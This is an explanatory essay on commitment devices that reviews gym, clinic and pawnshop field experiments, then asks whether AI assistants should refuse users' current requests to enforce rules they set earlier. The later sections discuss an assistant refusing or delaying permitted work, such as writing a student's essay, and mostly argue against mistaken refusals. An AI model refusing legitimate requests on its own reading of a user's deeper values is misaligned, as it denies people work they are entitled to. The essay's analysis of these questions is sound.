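Whether people approve of having been held to a choice depends on when researchers ask them and on who answers. Some economists instead use people's behaviour to estimate what a commitment device was worth to everyone who used it, including those who failed. These estimates are often less favourable than the survey results.

### How choices become a welfare estimate

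A welfare estimate has to put a value on things that have no price, such as the effort of going to the gym and the health it brings. Carrera and colleagues estimated these values by comparing how often gym members went, expected to go and wanted to go.

The survey had asked members how often they expected to go at payments of up to $12 a visit. The researchers then randomly chose some members to receive such a payment and counted their visits. The gap between forecast and actual visits shows how far β̃ exceeds β. How often members wanted to go is harder to observe, so the researchers inferred it from the behaviour change premium.

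The researchers estimated the health benefit of a visit by extending the trends in forecast and actual attendance to the fee, payable later, at which the two would meet. A fee equal to the later health benefit would leave members no net later payoff to discount by β, so even those who were wrong about their own β would forecast their attendance correctly. This method put the benefit at $9.66 a visit, in line with estimates from public health research.

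Members' β was 0.55 on average, though they believed it was 0.84, so when the day came they valued the $9.66 at only about $5.30. They skipped any visit that took more than $5.30 of effort, although by the long-run criterion every visit that takes less than $9.66 of effort is worth making. Pushing the average member to make one more visit could therefore leave them better off by at most about $4.40.

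Members who had read about other people's overoptimism had an estimated β̃ of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for those who had not, but the estimates of β and of the health benefit were nearly the same in both groups. This pattern supports the estimates because it is what one would expect if the information changed only members' beliefs about themselves.

### Whose preferences should count

The long-run criterion treats the extra weight people give to the present as an error. Critics object that this assumes the answer. On the morning of the visit, the gym member from the earlier example prefers to stay at home, and nothing in her behaviour shows that this preference is the mistaken one. Carrera and colleagues use the criterion but acknowledge that it is controversial.

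One reply is that the member wants to skip the visit only on the day itself. On every earlier day she thinks it is worth making, and afterwards she is glad she went. But the day of the visit is also the only day on which she feels the effort, so counting days can't settle which preference should count.

Rasmusen (2012) defends a similar conclusion without giving priority to the earlier preferences. He treats the person now and the person later as two people and asks whether one could compensate the other. In the gym example, the later person gains 10 in health and the present one loses 8 in effort, so the later person could in principle compensate the present one and still be better off. Rasmusen applies this reasoning to a smoking ban, but notes that it depends on the later person having enough money to pay and the present one being willing to take it.

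Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, favours a criterion he developed with Antonio Rangel that defines welfare by what people choose, without assuming anything about hidden goals. Roughly, one option is better than another if people never pick the second when they could have the first. This avoids favouring either the earlier or the later choice, but it often gives no answer. The gym member chooses the visit a week ahead and rejects it on the day, so the criterion can't rank going against not going.

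The dispute matters much less when a commitment fails. The penalty of 6 helps the gym member by one standard and hurts her by the other. The penalty of 2, which she ends up paying, hurts her by both. She loses 2 by the long-run criterion and 1 by her preferences on the day, because she then gives the later payment half its weight. Someone who rejects the long-run criterion therefore has reason to doubt claims that a commitment helped people, but little reason to doubt that a failed one hurt them.

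### Why members exercised more and ended up worse off

Carrera and colleagues estimate that, by the long-run criterion, members who accepted the 8-visit contract lost an average of $7.91, compared with $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. Yet the 12-visit incentive added 3.51 visits among members who had wanted it.

A rough calculation shows how both can be true. If an extra visit is worth at most $4.40, then 3.51 extra visits are worth at most about $15. But 35 percent of the members who took up the contract missed the target and gave up $80, an average loss of $28 per member. The average member therefore lost at least about $13 overall. In the researchers' model, the contract adds only 2.47 visits, worth at most $11, so the loss is at least about $17, close to their estimate of $18.69.

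A minority of members had these losses. Members who reached 12 visits kept their $80, and some of them would have reached the target anyway. A member who went 11 times did nearly all of the extra exercise and still lost the full $80.

If we also count the gain to whoever keeps the forfeited money, the contract did slightly more good than harm, because the extra visits were on average worth the effort. This is a sensible standard for a government or an employer, but the gain to others does not compensate the member who lost $80.

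The estimate also relies on members' own view of how much exercise helps them. If they underrate it, the contract did more good than estimated. To make up for $28 in lost payments, each of the 3.51 extra visits would have to be worth at least $8 more than the effort it takes, or more than $13 in total. That is possible, but well above the $9.66 that members seemed to have in mind. Using members' preferences on the day would make the contract look even worse, since the extra visits would also count as losses.

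### Why a payment for each visit did better

Carrera and colleagues compared the 12-visit contract with a simple subsidy. Offering the contract raised attendance by an average of 1.22 visits across all members, including those who declined it. Paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have raised attendance by the same amount. Because the payments themselves make members better off, the researchers left them out and compared only the health benefits and the effort of attending. By that measure, the subsidy produced a gain of $4.39 per member, far more than the contract did.

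One reason is that a subsidy spreads the extra visits more evenly across people. A person's first extra visit usually falls on a fairly convenient day, and each further visit takes more effort. It is therefore better for every member to make 1.5 extra visits than for half of them to make three, unless that half needs the push more. The members who signed did not need it more than the others.

A subsidy also spreads visits more evenly over time than a contract does. Early in the four weeks, a member under contract can put visits off because there are plenty of days left to reach 12. Near the deadline, the member has to go even on inconvenient days. The attendance records show this pattern, with the contract's effect largest towards the end.

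The gym example shows another advantage of subsidies. Suppose the gym pays the member 10 for each visit. This brings the later benefits to 20, which she values at 10 on the day, so she goes when the effort is 8 and stays at home when a cold raises it to 12. Both choices are right by the long-run criterion. The penalty of 6 leads to the same visits but charges her 6 each time a cold keeps her at home. For the members of the real gym, Carrera and colleagues estimate that the best subsidy is $7.54 a visit.

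However, someone has to fund the subsidy, and most of the money goes to visits that people would have made anyway. Members make about eight visits every four weeks, so a payment of $1.90 per visit costs roughly $16 per member over that period. An employer might recover the cost through smaller bonuses, but a person who wants help with exercise can't arrange such a subsidy alone.

### Prepaid doctor visits in India

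*Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied contracts in which people risked their own money, whereas the gym members gave up money that the researchers had offered them. The participants were 1,725 villagers in Punjab who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. A doctor held a weekly clinic in each village and charged 30 rupees a visit, roughly an hour's farm wage. Medical guidelines recommend a check-up every two months, or three over the six-month study.

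Some villagers could buy a fixed contract. They paid 135 rupees in advance, 90 for three visits and 45 as an extra deposit, and the clinic returned 15 rupees of the deposit at each visit. Each visit therefore earned them 15 rupees on the day instead of costing them 30. Others could choose the size of the extra deposit, starting from zero. A random half of the villagers also received a 50 percent discount.

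At full price, about 14 percent of people bought each kind of contract. Of those who could choose their own deposit, over 80 percent chose zero. Contracts hardly changed how many people saw the doctor. In the group without a contract or discount, 8.9 percent went at least once, compared with 9.5 percent of those offered the fixed contract and 9.9 percent of those offered the flexible one. Between 62 and 77 percent of buyers never went, depending on the version of the contract. Blood pressure did not improve either.

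The discount made the contracts much more popular, with 26 percent buying the fixed version and 39 percent the flexible one. But people offered a discounted contract were no more likely to see the doctor than people offered only the discount. The lower price mostly attracted buyers who did not follow through.

Bai and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.365 and β̃ of 0.795. In their model, most villagers realise that they might put off seeing the doctor but underestimate how strong an incentive they need. By the long-run criterion, offering the fixed contract cost the average villager 5.08 rupees, and offering the flexible one cost 4.12 rupees. These averages include the large majority who declined, so the loss per buyer was much greater.

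The figure for β is hard to believe because it implies that about 40 percent of villagers gave no weight to the future when the time came to see the doctor. Bai and colleagues concede that the estimate is arguably too low. They suggest that some people may have signed under social pressure, or because the offer briefly made them worry about their blood pressure. In a later survey, 12 percent of buyers mentioned persuasion or pressure as a reason. Forgetting seems a less likely explanation, since home visits to remind people about the clinic made no difference.

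Bai and colleagues make a simpler calculation that doesn't need an estimate of β. The group offered the fixed contract at full price paid for 136 visits and made 47 of them. To break even, each visit made would have to be worth 115 rupees. That seems plausible, since villagers typically spent 150 rupees on a visit to treat an illness.

However, this calculation counts all 47 visits as due to the contract. At the attendance rate of the group without contracts, people would have made about 39 of them anyway. The contract thus added perhaps eight visits, while buyers forfeited about 4,000 rupees on the 89 they missed, or about 500 rupees for each extra visit. The difference in attendance could easily be due to chance, so the true cost might be much higher or lower. If check-ups prevent enough strokes, an extra visit could be worth 500 rupees or more. Bai and colleagues accept that the contracts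 might then be worthwhile, though the buyers who stayed away would still have lost their money.

When the researchers simulated raising the extra deposit from 15 to 45 rupees a visit, the average loss of 5.08 rupees became a gain of 8.38, because the larger incentive got most buyers to the doctor. The gym member's results improved in the same way when her penalty rose from 5 to 6.

This is a reason to doubt weak contracts, but it gives only limited support for strong ones. The model assumes that villagers know in advance how much trouble a visit will be, so nobody loses the larger deposit because a visit turns out to be harder than expected. It also assumes that a larger deposit never discourages anyone, although most people who could choose their deposit chose none.

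### Borrowers who refused a helpful structure

The Indian clinic kept the fees for visits that patients did not make, so it could profit from failed contracts. Pawnshops have an even stronger interest in their customers' failure. A pawnshop lends money against an item, usually gold jewellery, and keeps the item if the borrower does not repay. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied a large lender in Mexico City that lent 70 percent of the gold's value at 7 percent interest a month. Borrowers had 90 days to repay, plus a 15-day grace period, and could pay at any time. If they did not fully repay or renew the loan, they lost the gold and whatever they had already paid.

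On average, borrowers thought they had a 92 percent chance of getting their gold back, but 44 percent of loans ended in default. The lender earned 43 percent of the loan from a borrower who defaulted and 22.5 percent from one who repaid on the last day.

In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson argues that many private institutions restrict people's choices in ways that help them, though people seldom ask for these restrictions. For example, a firm with set hours and a demanding boss gets more work out of its staff than they might manage alone. Pawnshops, by contrast, give borrowers freedom that many use badly.

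The researchers designed a contract with three equal monthly payments and a late fee of 2 percent of the payment due. Each day, a computer randomly decided whether a branch would offer only the usual flexible contract, only the structured one, or a choice between them. The experiment covered six branches and about 4,500 borrowers. Customers did not know in advance which contract they would be offered, and about 96 percent took a loan whichever they were offered.

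| | Flexible contract only | Structured contract only | Choice of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans with monthly payments | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Average cost to the borrower | 942 pesos | 759 pesos | 930 pesos |
| Loans that ended in default | 44% | 36% | 40% |

Imposing the structure cut the cost of borrowing by 183 pesos, or 19 percent, even counting late fees. About half of the saving came from borrowers losing their gold less often, and most of the rest from lower interest because they repaid sooner. But only 11 percent chose the structure when given the choice.

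The experiment also shows how the structure affected people who would have refused it. Borrowers who wanted the structure got it in both the second and third groups, so the groups differ only in that the second also imposed it on the 89 percent who would have turned it down. The average cost was 171 pesos lower in the second group, and dividing by 0.89 gives an average saving of about 192 pesos for each person who would have refused. This assumes that monthly payments work equally well whether or not the borrower chose them. Too few people chose the structure to tell whether they gained more or less than the others.

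Some people could have lost money even though the average saving was 192 pesos. DiTraglia and colleagues used survey answers to look for groups whose costs the structure would raise, and only about 1 percent of the people who would have refused it belonged to one. But individuals within a group can differ, so without further assumptions, the data prove only that at least 28 percent of all borrowers saved money.

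Lower costs also don't necessarily mean higher welfare. Most customers had pawned their gold in an emergency, and paying early may have meant going without something else. When the researchers counted travel and a day's minimum wage for every trip to the branch, the saving was still 183 pesos. It fell to 107 pesos when they assumed that people had to borrow at 7 percent a month to pay early. Ordinary impatience can't explain the refusals, because a borrower would need to discount the future by more than 1,000 percent a year to prefer the flexible contract. The average borrower was therefore probably better off, but these checks don't measure the hardship of finding the money in the first month.

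Overconfidence is a more plausible reason for refusing the structured contract. *The controlled choice design and private paternalism in pawnshop borrowing* (McIntosh, Meza and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft, found that among people who would have refused, nearly all of the savings went to those who had been certain of recovering their gold. A survey measure of present bias did not explain the savings, although the measure was crude. Returning customers who had already had the structured contract were no more likely than others to choose it, but few customers returned during the experiment.

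The researchers in this experiment overrode decisions not to commit, whereas enforcing a contract upholds a decision to commit. The results therefore can't show that people should be held to commitments they asked for, but they do show that refusing a commitment is weak evidence that someone would not benefit from it. People can also overestimate how well a commitment will work. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their borrowers with American payday borrowers, who valued an incentive to avoid further loans but found it less effective than they had expected.

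### What decides whether people gain

The failure rate alone does not determine whether a commitment helps. Under the structured pawn contract, 36 percent of loans still ended in default, and almost the same share of gym members missed the 12-visit target. Yet the pawn contract saved borrowers money on average, while the gym contract left members worse off.

A gym member who missed the target lost $80, whereas late fees on the pawn loans averaged only 32 pesos, and the lender could collect them only from borrowers who eventually repaid. Borrowers who defaulted under the structure lost less than they would have otherwise. The share of loans on which people made payments but still lost their gold fell from 12 percent to about 5 percent, perhaps because the first deadline made people consider early on whether they could repay.

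Small penalties are safe only if they change behaviour or cost people little when they fail. Pawn borrowers who promised to pay every month, with no fee for missing a payment, did not clearly save anything. The Indian deposit was also too small to change most buyers' behaviour, but they lost all of it and the prepaid fees. As the gym example showed, a larger penalty helps only if people can usually comply.

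Removing an option avoids the need to guess the right penalty, which makes overconfidence less dangerous. Suppose the gym member could make it impossible to skip a visit. She would gain 2 on a good day and lose 2 on a day when a cold raised the effort to 12. If q is again the share of bad days, her average gain would be

2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q,

which is positive as long as fewer than half of her days are bad. With the penalty of 6, the limit was a quarter.

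That advantage disappears if the bad days are very bad. If she has flu and the visit takes 30 in effort, forcing her to go leaves her 20 worse off, and the device does more harm than good if this happens on more than one day in 11. Removing options is therefore best suited to temptations people can safely do without even on their worst days. The customers who tried a menu of only healthy food, for example, were no less satisfied with it. For savings that a family might need in an emergency, a penalty they can afford to pay is safer than a lock with no exceptions.

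Being more aware of one's present bias also helps only up to a point. The pawn borrowers who felt certain of repaying refused a structure that would have saved them money. Many of the Indian villagers seem to have known themselves well enough to buy a contract, but not well enough to choose one that worked. In both cases, many people who were left to decide for themselves chose the wrong contract, and enforcing the Indian contracts as written only added to the buyers' losses.

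A gym could waive the penalty for members who miss the target, but if members expected this, the contract would no longer motivate them. The gym could instead share the forfeited money equally among everyone who signed. At the failure rate in the experiment, each signer would get back about $28, which would turn the average loss of $18.69 into a gain of about $9. Members would still have $80 at stake, so the incentive would remain. But the contract would then resemble a bet, and some people would join because they expected to win money from those who failed.

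## AI assistants that hold users to values they set earlier

People who ask an AI assistant to hold them to a goal usually give it much less detail than a gym contract, which sets the penalty for a missed target in advance. An assistant with a memory can store a value profile, which lists the values, goals or limits that a user wants it to respect. The user will eventually ask for something that conflicts with the profile.

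Suppose a student tells her assistant in September never to write her essays, because she wants to learn to write. At eleven one night in December, with an essay due at nine the next morning, she asks it to write one. Setting aside whether her school forbids this, which would be a separate reason to decline, the assistant could enforce the September rule with anything from a flat refusal to almost no resistance.

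| Response | What the assistant does | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Offers to discuss an outline but won't write the essay | A betting company turning away someone on a self-exclusion register |
| Delay | Writes the essay, but only after half an hour | Phone Dashboard's delayed snooze |
| Ask | Asks what has changed and accepts any answer | The savings account whose owner alone judged what counted as an emergency |
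| Remind | Mentions the September rule, then writes the essay | The label on a holiday savings account |
| Comply | Writes the essay without comment | No commitment device |

A delay works poorly in this case because the pressure of a deadline lasts all night, whereas the urge to open Facebook may fade within half an hour. Delaying until the next day would amount to refusing, because the essay is due at nine.

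### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive while remaining faithful to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

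The Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) ranked its own rules first, then instructions from developers, who build applications on its models, and then instructions from users. When two instructions come from the same level, the later one supersedes the earlier one. The student made both the September rule and the December request, so the request takes precedence. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

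Under the 2025 version, a model that can't tell whether a user has changed the subject should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies, while considering how much time has passed between messages. That would give the model more reason to enforce a rule from an hour ago than one from three months ago. It would give almost no reason to enforce the student's rule, because her current request is clear.

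The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on memories and past conversations. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user says so. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

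These principles matter for a value profile because an assistant can fill one in without being asked. The student said "never", so she set a standing rule. If she had said only that she wanted to write one particular essay herself, the assistant should not have turned that into a rule. If it had only noticed over three months that she seemed keen to learn, that would not have justified refusing to write the essay.

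In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also discusses a user who might regret sending an angry email, and a harder choice that better serves the user's "deeper commitments". The model can raise such considerations when appropriate, but it should not act as though the user has already changed their mind just because it expects them to.

In the essay case, the student made a decision in September, so the assistant doesn't have to predict one. The chain of command, not the warning about predictions, therefore settles which of her two decisions should count. Together, the rules seem to favour a reminder or a question, followed by the essay if she still wants it.

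Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since most people who regret one do so by the next morning. But the student may be relieved the next morning and only regret her decision in June, when she has to write an exam essay without help.

A user can get firmer enforcement by becoming a developer. OpenAI notes that some people both build an application and use it. If the student built a simple writing app and put her rule in its developer instructions, the chain of command would require the model to enforce the rule no matter what she typed in the chat. She could still edit the instructions, but that takes more effort than typing a request. A school could set the same rule for its pupils, though that would be the school's restriction and not a commitment device.

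According to the 2025 document, ChatGPT can drop parts of a very long conversation, and the user may not know which parts the model can still access. If a student stated her rule at the start of such a conversation, the assistant might later write her essay because it no longer had the rule, and she might think it had decided to make an exception.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and the latest revision may have widened the contrast. A model guided by character would presumably act as a good tutor or friend would. That leaves it more room to hold the student to her rule, but makes it harder for her to predict, when she sets the rule, whether the model will enforce it.

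Study and learning modes take a simpler approach. The chatbot responds with questions and hints instead of a finished answer, and the user can switch the mode off. This makes it a soft commitment device, much like HabitLab's interventions. It may help a student who would otherwise ask for the answer out of habit, but a student who has decided she wants a finished essay can quickly switch it off.

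### A trial of an assistant that watched people's screens

The most direct evidence comes from *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, which tested an assistant called INA with 22 students and job-seekers during everyday use of their own computers. All reported at least moderate trouble with digital distraction, and the researchers paid them about $1 per hour of use, up to $72. Each participant used three programs for a week each, in random order. One only recorded activity, and another asked users what they intended to do in each session and reminded them every 25 minutes.

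INA also asked users for an intention, then asked up to two questions to make it more precise. A user who typed "study" might have to say which subject and whether they would use textbooks or online courses. Every two seconds, an AI model compared the screen with the stated intention and gave a score from 0 (complete alignment) to 1. If the score stayed at 0.5 or above for four seconds, INA showed a polite question, such as whether the user would like to return to studying. It repeated the question every 30 seconds until the user returned, and then praised them.

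Users spent an estimated 10.4 percent of their time off task with INA, compared with 16.6 percent with the simple reminder. At the average use of 2.9 hours a day, that is a difference of roughly 10 minutes a day. Users also rated their sessions with INA as slightly closer to their intentions (4.44 out of 5, versus 4.23).

The off-task figures are less reliable than the ratings because they come from the same scoring method that triggered the notifications. When users marked a notification as wrong, INA also scored similar activity more leniently, which could lower the measured time off task even if behaviour did not change. With only 50 such corrections, the distortion is probably small. The ratings avoid this problem, but users could easily tell which program was designed to help them more, and this may have influenced their ratings.

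Much of the benefit may have come simply from stating an intention. On a five-point scale of concentration, users scored 2.90 with the program that only recorded activity, 3.34 with the simple reminder and 3.74 with INA. About half of the total improvement therefore came with the simple reminder, which had no information about what was on the screen. In interviews about the reminder, 17 of the 22 participants said that entering an intention had helped them. One said it felt like definitively deciding what to do.

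This suggests that writing down the September rule might help the student somewhat even if the assistant never enforces it. But people in the trial wrote down a new intention for every session, and sessions averaged 46 minutes, so they were reminded of much more recent decisions than a rule set last term.

### Why users complained

Nine of the 22 participants complained that INA interrupted their work or added to their load, and users rated it more disruptive than either of the other programs. Eight disliked the effort of answering the opening questions. One wondered why they had to re-enter the same information at the start of each session.

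That complaint is a reason to use a value profile, which would spare users the repetition. But a stored answer can go out of date. Over two weeks, the participants entered 1,248 different intentions, or about 57 each. Values should change far more slowly than plans for the next hour, but an assistant still has to work out what an old value implies for a new task.

Some participants also worried about privacy. One turned INA off when making payments, and another found it impressive but somewhat concerning that INA had recognised a private chat and told them not to get distracted. The paper says about half of the users raised privacy concerns, but its interview counts classify only five people's comments as negative. An assistant that enforces values needs to know a lot about a person's life, so the people who most want its help may have to reveal the most about themselves.

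INA did not favour work over leisure. If a user intended to rest and watch YouTube, it treated a work messenger as the distraction. This avoids a problem that a clinic in Peru would have had if it had enforced only healthy snack choices. The student's assistant should likewise hold her to a rule only because she set it, not because its developer approves of students writing their own essays.

Stricter enforcement could also go wrong because INA makes mistakes. In a test using recorded computer sessions, it classified 87.8 percent of moments correctly. The published scores imply that it missed about a quarter of the distractions and wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of the moments when the person was on task.

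Even with that low error rate, a sizable share of INA's flags can be wrong, because most people are on task most of the time. If someone is distracted for 100 out of every 1,000 moments, INA would correctly flag about 76 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 900, so almost a quarter of its flags would be mistakes. In the field trial, users rated only 161 notifications and marked 31 percent of them as incorrect.

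Many users found mistaken pop-ups irritating, even though they could ignore them. A mistaken refusal the night before a deadline could do much more harm. INA never refused anything, and its users could dismiss a notification or press a stop button, so the trial provides evidence only about reminders, not about holding users to their earlier values when they object.

### How often a change of mind would be a lapse

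Field studies of people who reopened their choices show roughly how often an assistant would be wrong to hold users to their original choices. In Malawi, 34 percent of people moved money to the earlier date and 31 percent moved it to the later one. An assistant that treated every change as a lapse would have been wrong at least 48 percent of the time, since moving money later is the opposite of giving in to temptation.

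It would probably have been wrong about most of the others too. If random changes of mind are equally common in both directions, they account for about 31 of every 34 moves towards the earlier date. Temptation and anything else that makes people want money sooner would account for the other 3, or about one in 11. That share could be higher if some people had systematic reasons to wait longer.

An assistant that enforces students' rules against having it write their essays would lack this comparison. It would see students ask for essays despite their rule, but few would ask for a stricter one. Every change of mind it saw would then look like temptation, as in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, though nearly everyone in that experiment could have had a good reason to switch.

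The timing of a request is a better clue. In Malawi, people revised their choices more towards early money when the payment was less than a week away. Similarly, the student's request would look less suspicious if she made it three weeks before her deadline. But real emergencies also matter most just before a deadline. If she lost three days to illness in November, she would have no reason to ask for an essay until she ran out of time to write it.

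Such a request may be only slightly more likely to be a lapse when a deadline is close. In a made-up example, half of these requests on an ordinary night are lapses and half have a good reason. On the night before a deadline, lapses are three times as common and good reasons are twice as common, so the share of requests that are lapses rises only from 50 to 60 percent.

Whether 60 percent is enough depends on what the mistakes cost. Take the gym member's numbers again, so that writing the essay costs the student 8 in effort and brings 10 in learning later. If she is having a lapse, a refusal that makes her write it gains her 2. If she has a good reason and can't finish in time, suppose that a refusal costs her 6. With a 60 percent chance of a lapse, refusing is worth

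0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2

on average. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse were above 75 percent.

Asking a question is much weaker than refusing, but also much safer. Suppose a question persuades one in four students who are having a lapse, annoys every student, which subtracts 0.1, and does no other harm. Its net benefit is then 0.6 × 0.25 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.2. Unlike refusing, asking doesn't require the assistant to be good at telling lapses from emergencies.

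### What is different about an assistant

The numbers above hold only if a refusal works, but the student can open another chatbot. With a β of 0.5, she values the 10 in learning at only 5 that night, 3 less than the effort, so she will use any alternative that involves less than 3 in hassle. If the hassle of switching is 1, she will switch, get her essay and end up 1 worse off by the long-run criterion than if the first assistant had written it. Weak penalties can also leave people worse off without changing what they do.

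Like embarrassment, though, the hassle of replacing an assistant is felt at once, so present bias does not lead people to discount it. The hassle may also grow as the assistant accumulates the student's notes, drafts and reading list. As assistants learn more about their users, a refusal will become more effective at preventing lapses, but it will also do more harm when it is mistaken.

Competition pushes developers toward leniency. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will do worse in an open market. But developers may also lose users over useful restrictions. The student might prefer a strict assistant when she chooses one in September, but in December she will prefer whichever one writes the essay, and the developer earns money from her both times. Some people do choose tools such as Freedom, which has no override, so the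 market does not eliminate strictness.

A value is also harder to check than a savings target. A bank can see whether a client has deposited 150 pesos, but a student's rule "never write my essays" doesn't specify whether the assistant may suggest an outline, rewrite a clumsy paragraph or translate a draft. The student has no deposit at stake, so nobody can calculate what she loses by breaking the rule. To find out whether the rule had helped, a researcher would have to assess her writing, which might take a year.

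On the other hand, an assistant, unlike a gym contract, can ask the student what has changed. The question may prompt her to think, but her answer proves little because people can invent an emergency. Participants in the American savings experiment seem to have expected this of themselves. If an assistant accepts any reason, its user will soon learn that she doesn't need a good one.

Questions may be more useful when the user sets the rule than later. In the test of INA, asking users to clarify their intention raised the share of correct judgements from 80.5 to 87.1 percent, whereas correcting its mistakes afterwards raised it to 84.5. The student's assistant could ask in September whether the rule covers outlines, what should happen if she is ill, and whether she wants a reminder or a refusal. She would then choose how strict the rule should be, as well as what it says, while the deadline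 was far away.

The assistant can also keep count of the exceptions a user asks for. The student may ask for an essay just this once and want the rule to stand otherwise, like the HabitLab users who turned off an intervention but asked to see the prompt again next time. If she has done this four times since September, the assistant can tell her. That is useful to someone who believes each exception is the last. It may not be enough, though, since seeing a graph of their own past visits did not change gym members' forecasts of future visits.

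### The case for holding firm

The student said "never" in September because she knew she would be tempted on nights like this one. An assistant that always follows her latest instruction would keep the rule only when she didn't need it, so it couldn't give her the help she asked for.

An assistant that refuses is also following a judgment she made herself, calmly and about exactly this situation, rather than putting its own judgment above hers. OpenAI worries about a different case, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants. A refusal still leaves her free to write the essay herself, with as much help on the outline as her rule allows, or to go elsewhere.

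Some people come to appreciate this firmness. One BetStop user was glad that leaving the register was hard. A strict assistant might also spare users a more rigid tool. One person the INA researchers interviewed had to disable a website blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time. An assistant that applied the rule according to its purpose could have allowed the lesson and still blocked the rest.

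### The case for following the latest instruction

The student knows things in December that neither she nor the assistant knew in September. She may have fallen ill, switched to a course where essays hardly matter, or found that the rule was making her miserable. The assistant would have to judge from a few lines of text whether she is having a lapse, and the evidence from Malawi suggests that it would often be wrong.

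Nearly a third of the gym members accepted a contract that rewarded them for exercising less, though almost none can have had a good reason to. Setting a rule in a chat takes even less thought than signing a contract. A student who has just read an article about AI and learning may type "never write my essays" and forget it by the evening. An assistant that treated that sentence as a binding request to refuse would give it more weight than she did.

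OpenAI describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of people, so one policy on old instructions would apply to people with very different lives. If even one user in 1,000 met a mistaken refusal, that would affect hundreds of thousands of people. A developer that trained its models to overrule people for the sake of their deeper values would also give those models a reason to disobey that could apply in almost any situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a model that searches their old statements for grounds to refuse.

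This seems the better argument as long as the user has said nothing about enforcement. The case for holding firm is much stronger if she explicitly chose to have the assistant refuse her requests on a narrow task, after it explained how she could cancel. Her choice then resembles a Phone Dashboard limit that she can change from the next day, and she would have little reason to complain that the assistant misread a passing remark.

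OpenAI could offer this without changing its chain of command. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can send the model system messages that users cannot override. If the student locked her rule in a settings menu, the company could send it as one of these messages until a day after she unlocked it. The rule would then outrank her December request. She could still get around it by using another chatbot. The rule would also need an exception for illness that she couldn't get just by saying she was ill, which may be impossible without asking for private documents.

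A trial could show whether people would welcome this. Researchers could recruit students who had chosen refusal and, each time one asked for an essay, randomly decide whether the assistant would refuse or comply, much as the experiment in Peru used chance to determine who was held to a snack. The researchers would need to ask the students how they felt that night, the next morning and at the end of term, and whether they had gone to another assistant.

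Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one with 22 people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60 to 70 percent, it would need about 350 students in each group. It should also keep surveying students who drop out, because those who most resented a refusal would be the first to leave.
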